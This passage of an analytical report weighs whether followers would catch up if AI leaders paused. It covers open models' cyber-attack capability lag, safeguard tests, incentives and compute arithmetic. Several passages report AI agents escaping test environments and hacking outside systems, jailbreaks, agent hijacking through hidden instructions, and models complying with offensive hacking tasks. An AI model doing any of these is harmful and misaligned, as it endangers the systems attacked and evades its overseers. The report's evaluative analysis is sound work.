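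The loss of control also has benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to particular tasks, and rely on a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including some of UK AISI's, also requires access to the weights.

### How far open models trail in cyberattacks

In July 2026, UK AISI reported that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month and 7-month figures come from different kinds of test.

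The first kind consists of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a software flaw, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. They range from tasks for a technically minded novice to ones that need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million *tokens* (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the five-month-old Opus 4.5.

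The second kind is the *cyber range*, a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a whole attack without help. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release. The lag of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to the best open model, and others may be further behind.

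UK AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The results also do not show whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. Still, a damaging attack usually requires many steps in sequence, so the longer lag may be the better guide to serious misuse.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured the difficulty of 291 cybersecurity tasks by how long people need to complete them, using times calibrated by ten professional security experts. It then estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a horizon of roughly three hours for the best closed models and a lag of 5.7 months for open ones. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* specifies that the lag is for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai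 model.

The frontier's time horizon has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which makes the lag easy to interpret. If the frontier doubles every *T* months, a model that is *L* months behind has a horizon of

2^(−L/T) = 2^(−5.7/5.7) = ½

of the frontier's. When the best closed model can manage three-hour tasks, the open one can manage tasks of about an hour and a half.

Money can offset some of this difference. When the researchers raised the token budget for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million, its horizon grew from 3.1 hours to 10.5. On the trend since 2024, that much growth would take about ten months. An open model might gain less than this closed one did, but open models are often cheaper to run. UK AISI estimates that a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts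 with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus.

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the frontier. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The institutes also used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models were able to run arbitrary code on the target in about 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

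This assessment, as published, does not give Kimi K3's lag in months. The six-month figure often attributed to it is McGuire's reading, from the interview with Froman. The lag may be slightly shorter, at about five months, because CAISI had already rated GLM-5.2 level with a model from February in cyber capability, and Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests. The institutes ran only a few tests, so both figures are plausible.

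Epoch AI built a version of its capabilities index using only cyber tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on this index in October, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The most recent result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that Raschka placed three months behind in general capability. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on one of these ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three runs out of ten and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to mean anything. Neither finished the institute's hardest range.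 Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. Counting from June, the lag is about four months to the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro and five to the release of its weights.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks; ranges | 4; just under 7 |
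| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | 4 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | GLM-5 | Tasks timed by experts | 5.7 |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Exploits; one range | About 6 (McGuire's reading) |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | 4–5 |

All of these estimates fall between four and seven months, which is close agreement for tests that differ so much. Part of the spread comes from the choice of tasks, as UK AISI's two figures for the same model show. The rest probably reflects which open model was newest and how recently the leading models had improved sharply. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that UK AISI had ever seen. The institute warned in July that its figure was not a prediction of whether open models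 would make the same advances. By December, an open model had matched an Anthropic model newer than Mythos Preview, and UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

A model's lag in cyber can be shorter or longer than its general lag. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with a December 2025 model overall but with a February 2026 model in cyber. Kimi K3 lagged further behind in cyber than overall, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links this difference to allegations that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers.

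A steady lag in months may not show when a dangerous ability arrives. In July, Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code in any of the 41 browser cases. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says that in October Moonshot reported that the model's successor did so in 81% of the tasks on an internal test of recently disclosed flaws. The internal test was different, with a hint for each task and three attempts, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of progress. But they suggest that an open model can go from failing at a serious kind of attack to often succeeding within one release.

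### How much harm the spread has caused

Capability tests measure what a model can do in a laboratory, and the harm outside it may be much smaller. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert revisits his claim that if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". He had argued that GLM-5.3 crossed the same capability threshold, and that there was little public sign of change more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. He expected security incidents to increase, but as a faster continuation of existing trends.

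He wrote the reassessment at the end of October, after a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that people called "Black October". He still largely held his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He also conceded that "fine" was too positive a word for a period in which companies have to spend considerable money changing how they work with software.

One of Lambert's better arguments is that an attack needs more than an exploit. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users. The model succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Lambert points out that to use these exploits, an attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. But the exploit used to be the part that required rare expertise,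 and a criminal group can probably manage the rest.

The evidence from GLM-5.3 may also have come too early to settle the question. UK AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, and Moonshot published its weights several days after Lambert's reassessment. A few months without a disaster is also weak evidence about rare, severe attacks.

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics within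 a week, which a hospital cannot do. The balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends on how quickly ordinary organisations repair their systems, and a lag of four to seven months gives slow ones little time.

### Testing whether followers are less careful

SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 are the most striking evidence that followers are less careful. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Constant refusal also denies help to people who are defending their own systems, but the difference between the two models is very large.

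CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and it held up against *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. But it refused none of the ten long exploit-development tasks that came without a stated malicious purpose. This fits SaferAI's result and suggests that Z.ai had trained the model to react more to stated intentions than to the danger of the work, so a competent attacker would avoid stating a malicious purpose.

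In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but far more than the American ones. It did better against *agent hijacking*, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to take control of another person's AI agent. No publicly available attack succeeded. When CAISI used attacks it had developed specially, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the American closed ones.

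Other Chinese models had weaker protection against hacking requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of UK AISI's narrow tasks, but the refusals hardly slowed the testers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in the December comparison with Mythos 5. That comparison does not show which developer was more careful, because Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards switched off.

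The leaders also look more careful in their published policies. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, a document in which a developer commits to certain tests and to action if the results are bad. Z.ai also published no results of its own on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards, according to CAISI. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed to embedded outside evaluators. The White House's voluntary framework adds an outside review of certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

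Followers' practices improved within a few months, though. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners and delayed releasing the weights while it worked on safety. It said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. But the delay lasted just weeks, and screening and monitoring protect only the copies that Z.ai runs itself.

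Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro by trying to remove dangerous skill from the weights. The company had noticed that hacking ability rose as it trained the model on general coding and security material, so it took the security-related data out of two stages of training. Maier reports that on Moonshot's internal exploit test, a version trained with the data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model was still capable of attacks. Maier nevertheless praises Moonshot for publishing the comparison, which developers rarely do.

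The leaders' record also weakens the premise. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was one of several such incidents. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers all disclosed cases in which agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. Disclosing incidents is itself a form of care, so a shorter list of disclosed incidents at Chinese companies would not prove that they have had fewer. Closed models can also have poor safeguards. Far.ai, another safety non-profit, tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across all kinds of requests, though the companies can fix these models after release.

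China regulates its AI developers, but its rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web. A Chinese company can therefore comply carefully with the law and still do little about the risks behind the catch-up objection. Xi Jinping has called for "human control" over AI while also backing open weights.

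McGuire argues that Chinese developers are less careful when they are close to the frontier, because they cut corners when they believe they can catch up. But in the second half of 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot both took more precautions as their models became more capable, perhaps because the dangers and the outside criticism had become harder to ignore. Two companies over a few months are too little evidence to show whether McGuire is right in general, but they do show that a follower's level of care can change during a pause.

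On this evidence, the followers were less careful than Anthropic about misuse in mid-2026, and the difference had narrowed somewhat by the end of the year. The jailbreaks of Google's and xAI's models make it harder to generalise about all leaders. These tests also do not cover failures of alignment, the accident that Amodei fears. A developer could do well at making its models refuse criminals' requests and badly at keeping them under human control, or the reverse.

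### Why developers open or close their models

Followers have commercial reasons to publish weights. An open model attracts customers who want privacy or control, and the developer can still sell access to it. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens for Kimi K3, more than some versions of the American flagships cost. Since few people can run so large a model themselves, many will pay someone to run it for them. But other hosting companies can also sell access to the same model.

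Developers also give public-spirited reasons. Moonshot argues that capability should spread gradually and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. In July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google urged the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, arguing that restrictions would drive innovation abroad and let China dominate the field. Some of these companies also have a financial interest, most obviously Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on. Anthropic did not sign, although Amodei says it has never advocated a ban.

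Companies that keep their weights closed can charge for access without competition from other hosts, which helps them recover training costs. They also keep the ability to stop misuse. Either motive could lead a follower to close its models as they improve. CAISI put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its July 2026 market value at $65 billion, about 600 times as much. Investors who pay that much expect very large earnings, and Z.ai may eventually decide that it can't produce them while giving away its best model.

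Developers change their minds about publishing weights often enough that the next open release can't be assumed. Within about three months, Z.ai published one model openly, withheld the weights of the next, and then published those too. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, kept its later flagship models closed, and published open-weight models again in 2025. But a decision to stop publishing weights affects only future models, so the capability available to everyone can rise but not fall.

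Moonshot's stated principle is that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and it says Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. UK AISI's tests match that claim only loosely, since they put the model level with Mythos 5 rather than behind it. If American companies paused and Moonshot kept to its principle, its open releases would stop at about the level of the leaders' last public models, though it could still train stronger models and sell access to them. But the commitment is voluntary, and Maier notes that outsiders cannot check the internal comparison behind it. Moonshot would also be most tempted to drop the commitment just as its models were about to take the lead.

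## Estimating how fast followers advance with their own compute and ideas

Even if followers could take nothing more from the leader, they would still have their own chips, researchers and models, as well as all published ideas. How soon they matched the leader's last model would depend mainly on how fast their compute grew and how fast better methods reduced the compute needed for a given capability.

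### How falling costs help both followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. A developer turns money into arithmetic operations by buying or renting chips, and then turns the operations into performance by training a model. If the developer invests *i* dollars, the performance *p* of its model is

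p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where fₕ converts dollars into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. In 2021 it cost $5.

The improvement has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the richest developers can reach levels no one has reached before.

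Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a very large company, a medium-sized one and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first none of them can afford to build a model with some new ability. As costs fall, the large company builds one first, then the medium-sized company, then the individual. By then the large company is far beyond that ability. A capability can therefore spread to almost everyone without the leader losing its lead.

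The lead shrinks at what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where extra performance is impossible or useless. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer makes them noticeably better. The performance effect then adds little to the leader's performance, while the access effect keeps bringing others closer.

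A pause imposes a ceiling only on the leader and any others who take part, whereas a natural ceiling would stop everyone. The access effect continues for developers outside the pause, so the leader's last model gets cheaper to match every month. The performance effect also continues for them, so they can go past the leader's level once they reach it.

If the leader only stops increasing its training compute, better methods will still improve its models. The frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year on the scale that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A leader that froze its training compute might therefore keep roughly half its speed.

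This may be too optimistic, because finding better methods also takes compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth of all compute, including compute for experiments, halves the growth of capability. A leader that stops training altogether gains no capability during the pause, though it can save up chips and methods for afterwards.

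### What compute buys at the frontier and below it

Compute matters more for setting a record than for matching an old one, as Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson found in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They collected the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They wanted to know how much of the difference between models came from compute, how much from progress that all developers shared, and how much from techniques that a single developer had (the "secret sauce"). To separate these, they fitted the equation

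Yᵢ = β₀ + β·log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ.

Yᵢ is the log-odds of model *i*'s score, ln(yᵢ/(1 − yᵢ)), and cᵢ is its training compute. The term δₜ depends on the period when the model came out, νⱼ depends on the developer, and εᵢ is the residual.

The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, scored 0.69 higher than models from the first period, October 2022 to September 2023, would have done with the same compute. One can express this gain as the extra compute that would have had the same effect:

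10^(δ/β) = 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5.

Shared progress had therefore cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year.

At the frontier, this gain was small compared with the gain from extra compute. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% after a correction for guessing. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much compute. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own techniques 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which Mertens and colleagues summarise as 80–90%.

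Compute savings were much larger below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues looked for the model with the least compute that scored at least 15%, a level that the best models had already passed in January 2023. The compute required fell by a factor of 50 over the period among major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 with small developers included.

These results explain why a pause helps followers so much. While the leader keeps multiplying its compute, a follower with few chips falls behind even if it has better methods. If all leaders had stopped in early 2023, a follower could have matched them by late 2024 with less than a seventh of their compute. To surpass them, it would still have needed much more compute or more years of improving its methods.

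The factors of 50 and 8,000 are too large to use for a pause, though. They apply to an easy level of performance and are based on the single most efficient model, which its developer may have tuned for this kind of test. The 7.5-fold gain is an average over many models, so it is a safer guide to how fast the compute needed to match a frozen frontier falls.

The study gives no clear sign that Chinese developers use compute better or worse than American ones. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. Their published coefficients imply about 7 times for Alibaba's Qwen team and 10 times for OpenAI, but the margin of error for OpenAI is so wide that the ranking could easily be different.

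The finding about the frontier may already be out of date. The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which use a lot of compute while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of these models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reports that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. So training compute probably explains less than 80–90% of today's frontier.

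The study also relies mainly on one test, and its compute figures for the large closed models are outside estimates. Neither problem seems to change the overall pattern. The results were similar without the models whose compute figures were least reliable, and also on a second test, of difficult mathematics. On that second test, compute explained about three-quarters of frontier performance, and shared progress was worth a factor of 11.

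### How fast better methods reduce the compute required

Estimates of algorithmic progress since late 2025 range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. At a threefold rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips would take about 1,000 of the same chips two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

Several methods give results near the lower end. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers the rate from the cost of running open-weight models on benchmarks. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, it estimates about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates 3.5-fold, using families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes.

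Ho and colleagues also used model families, measuring how much capability Meta's Llama models gained from additional compute and attributing any further improvement at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but it is very uncertain because it depends on only 12 Llama models. The range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. They excluded models trained on other models' outputs, so their figure is one of the better guides to how fast developers advance on their own.

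The highest estimates come from measuring catch-up directly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. That minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average. As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B and used about a tenth of the compute.

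A critic in the comments on the post suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result by making later models look efficient. Scher removed both, the estimates became 16 and 44, and the critic accepted that this answered the objection. But newer models may also do better because their developers optimised them for the benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

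This figure is too high for a follower that can take nothing more from the leader. Scher deliberately counts models that learned from stronger ones, because followers can normally do that. A follower cut off from the leader could still use its own large models as teachers, but they would be weaker than the models it was trying to match.

Epoch AI reviewed most of these estimates in February and put progress at tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It thinks much of this progress comes from better training data, including text that other models generated. If so, Epoch's figure also includes some progress borrowed from other models.

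| Estimate | What it is based on | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open-weight models | About 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Average of 809 models on one test | About 3.5-fold |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Model families of different sizes | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models that did not learn from others | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
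| Epoch AI | Review of earlier estimates | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Scher | Least compute used at each capability level | 20-fold (2 to 200) |

For own progress, three- to sixfold a year seems the most reasonable range, with tenfold as a high case.

The rate may also depend on how much compute a developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Earlier researchers had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

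They trace most of the difference to the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Its advantage grows with the size of the training run. By Epoch AI's reading, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using one good idea at ever larger scale. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments used tiny models and the conclusions about large ones rest on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude.

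If Gundlach and colleagues are right, new methods help individuals and small groups much less than the headline rates imply. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall only a little short of those rates, because it works at nearly the same scale. But if a follower's supply of chips stopped growing, its methods would probably improve more slowly.

### Whether ideas can make up for a tenfold compute gap

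In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI argued that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference. A new method narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If both become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

Followers might invent better methods faster than the leaders do. A shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute, and a failed experiment wastes less of it when training runs are small. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese laboratories had made genuine innovations. His examples include DeepSeek's and Moonshot's more efficient versions of *attention*, the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others.

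But research takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI found that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. It also found that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed transformer-based language models and reasoning models. Developers with more compute are therefore more likely to invent faster.

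Copying is easier, and sometimes very quick. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although they had limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained one of these, R1, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. In both cases, knowing that the result was possible helped others decide where to put their effort.

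Epoch AI still doubts that copying can offset a tenfold gap. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their work. MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying gave them everything they needed.

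This argument is convincing if every developer keeps advancing, but parts of it fail during a pause. A follower doesn't fall further behind during a three-month training run if the leader has paused. Reading the followers' papers also doesn't help the leader's researchers improve the leader's public models. The cost of experiments still slows the follower but doesn't stop it.

A pause could also slow followers by cutting off the supply of ideas to copy. If the leader stops research as well as training, followers can still copy what it has already revealed, which the AlphaFold and o1 cases suggest takes roughly four to seven months per breakthrough. After that, they depend on their own inventions. Nobody has measured how much their progress would slow, but the leaders' record of major innovations suggests the slowdown could be substantial. It would be much smaller if the leader stopped only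 training and kept publishing research.

### How much compute Chinese developers have

A tenfold gap in compute is a fair approximation for China and the United States. Parrack estimated about nine to one. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. The gap between some companies is wider. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

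Money is part of the reason. Chan reports that Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, planned to spend more than $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese developers also have much less income to reinvest. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

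Chinese companies get compute from domestic chipmakers, imports and data centres abroad. Domestic chips are the fastest-changing source. The Decoder, citing figures from the research firm IDC, reported that Chinese companies supplied about 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI processor cards shipped in China in 2025. Huawei supplied about half of the Chinese companies' cards. Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90% of the Chinese market.

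Card counts overstate the strength of China's chip industry, because each Chinese card has less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that share could fall to about 1% by 2028.

Observers disagree about what limits China's production of AI chips. Chan points to the factories, which cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and have to use older ones that produce more defective chips. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* instead blames a shortage of fast memory, which it expects to limit Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C-class processors in 2026. Chan gives a higher figure for the same year, with 750,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR chips expected. Chinese factories also aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

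Demand still far exceeds supply. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by August 2026 and that domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. Huawei has since brought forward the launch of a stronger chip, the Ascend 960DT, to early 2027, according to Thompson (2026) in *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'*.

Chip imports depend on decisions by both the US and Chinese governments. The US government allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies had to wait several months before they could order it, and then only for particular institutions and uses. The Chinese government wants its AI companies to have good chips but also to buy from Chinese suppliers.

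Chinese companies can also use chips outside China, which national totals may miss. Chan lists overseas compute and smuggled chips among the likely reasons Chinese laboratories have stayed so close to the frontier. According to Wing VC, the United States closed one route on 31 May 2026 by requiring a licence for sales to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer is. This covers only new purchases, so chips that Chinese subsidiaries already had in Singapore or Malaysia can stay in use. Chinese companies may also be able to rent chips from foreign cloud companies.

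The gap looks unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI thought in April that it would probably not narrow much within two or three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's had been growing about fourfold a year. China's share of the world total was falling, so its stock must have less than tripled. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in one quarter.

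National totals can overstate the gap, because matching a frozen model takes one successful training run and companies normally use most of their compute for experiments and customers. A company could move chips from those uses to one large run, or the Chinese government could pool several companies' chips. Either would make the effective gap smaller than tenfold, but would also slow research and reduce revenue.

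### A worked example

Take a follower that can put a tenth of the leader's compute into a training run, and assume that both use equally good methods when the pause begins. The leader then releases nothing better. The follower's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and better methods cut the compute required by a factor *a*. Its *effective compute*, which counts both improvements, therefore grows by *g* × *a* each year. It can afford to match the leader's last model after

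t = ln 10 ÷ ln(g × a) years.

If the follower doubles its compute and improves its methods threefold each year, its effective compute grows sixfold a year, and *t* is 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The table gives *t* in months for other rates.

| Growth of the follower's compute per year | Methods improve 3-fold | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 15 | 12 |
| 2-fold | 15 | 11 | 9 |
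| 3-fold | 13 | 10 | 8 |

Doubling is a plausible middle assumption, since China's stock grew less than threefold in 2025. With three- to sixfold progress in methods, the follower would have enough compute for the run in 11 to 15 months. The run itself might take another three months. The first row is probably too optimistic about the follower's progress if Gundlach and colleagues are right that methods improve more slowly when compute stops growing.

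The starting gap matters about as much as the growth rates. If the follower concentrates its chips and starts with a fifth of the leader's compute, it catches up in 8 to 11 months instead of 11 to 15. If it starts with a twentieth, it takes 14 to 20 months. If the pause also reduces the supply of new ideas so much that methods improve only twofold a year, a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 20 months.

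The same formula can be tested on the past. When both developers keep advancing, the follower's lag is the time the leader took to increase its effective compute tenfold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If methods also improve three- to sixfold a year, the formula gives a lag of 8 to 10 months, close to the eight months that secret test questions suggested for the spring of 2026. The match is some evidence that the inputs are roughly right, but it could be partly luck, since real followers also borrowed from the leaders and training compute may recently have grown more slowly.

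The forecast for a pause is longer than the past lag because the follower's compute grows more slowly than the leader's did. At their recent speed on the Epoch Capabilities Index, followers would close an eight-point gap in seven months, which is also shorter than the forecast. That speed includes whatever they gained from the leaders' outputs, so it is a better guide to a pause in which the leader keeps selling access to its models.

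AI that speeds up AI research could shorten all these times. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow over the next few years. Developers with more compute can run more AI systems to do research, which normally favours the leader. If the leader halted its research, only the followers would benefit from these systems.

After the follower matches the leader's last model, each further tenfold increase in effective compute would take it 11 to 15 months at the same rates, compared with 8 to 10 months for the leader before the pause. A follower working alone would therefore reach new capabilities later than the leader would have without a pause.

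## Estimating how much followers gain from training on the leaders' outputs

Working on its own, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need roughly 11 to 15 months to match a paused leader's last model. Distillation could shorten that, because the follower can train its own model (the *student*) on the outputs of the leader's finished model (the *teacher*). People disagree widely about how much time this saves. American officials have long attributed China's rapid progress to distillation, while some researchers think Chinese developers could manage fairly well without it.

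### How distillation works

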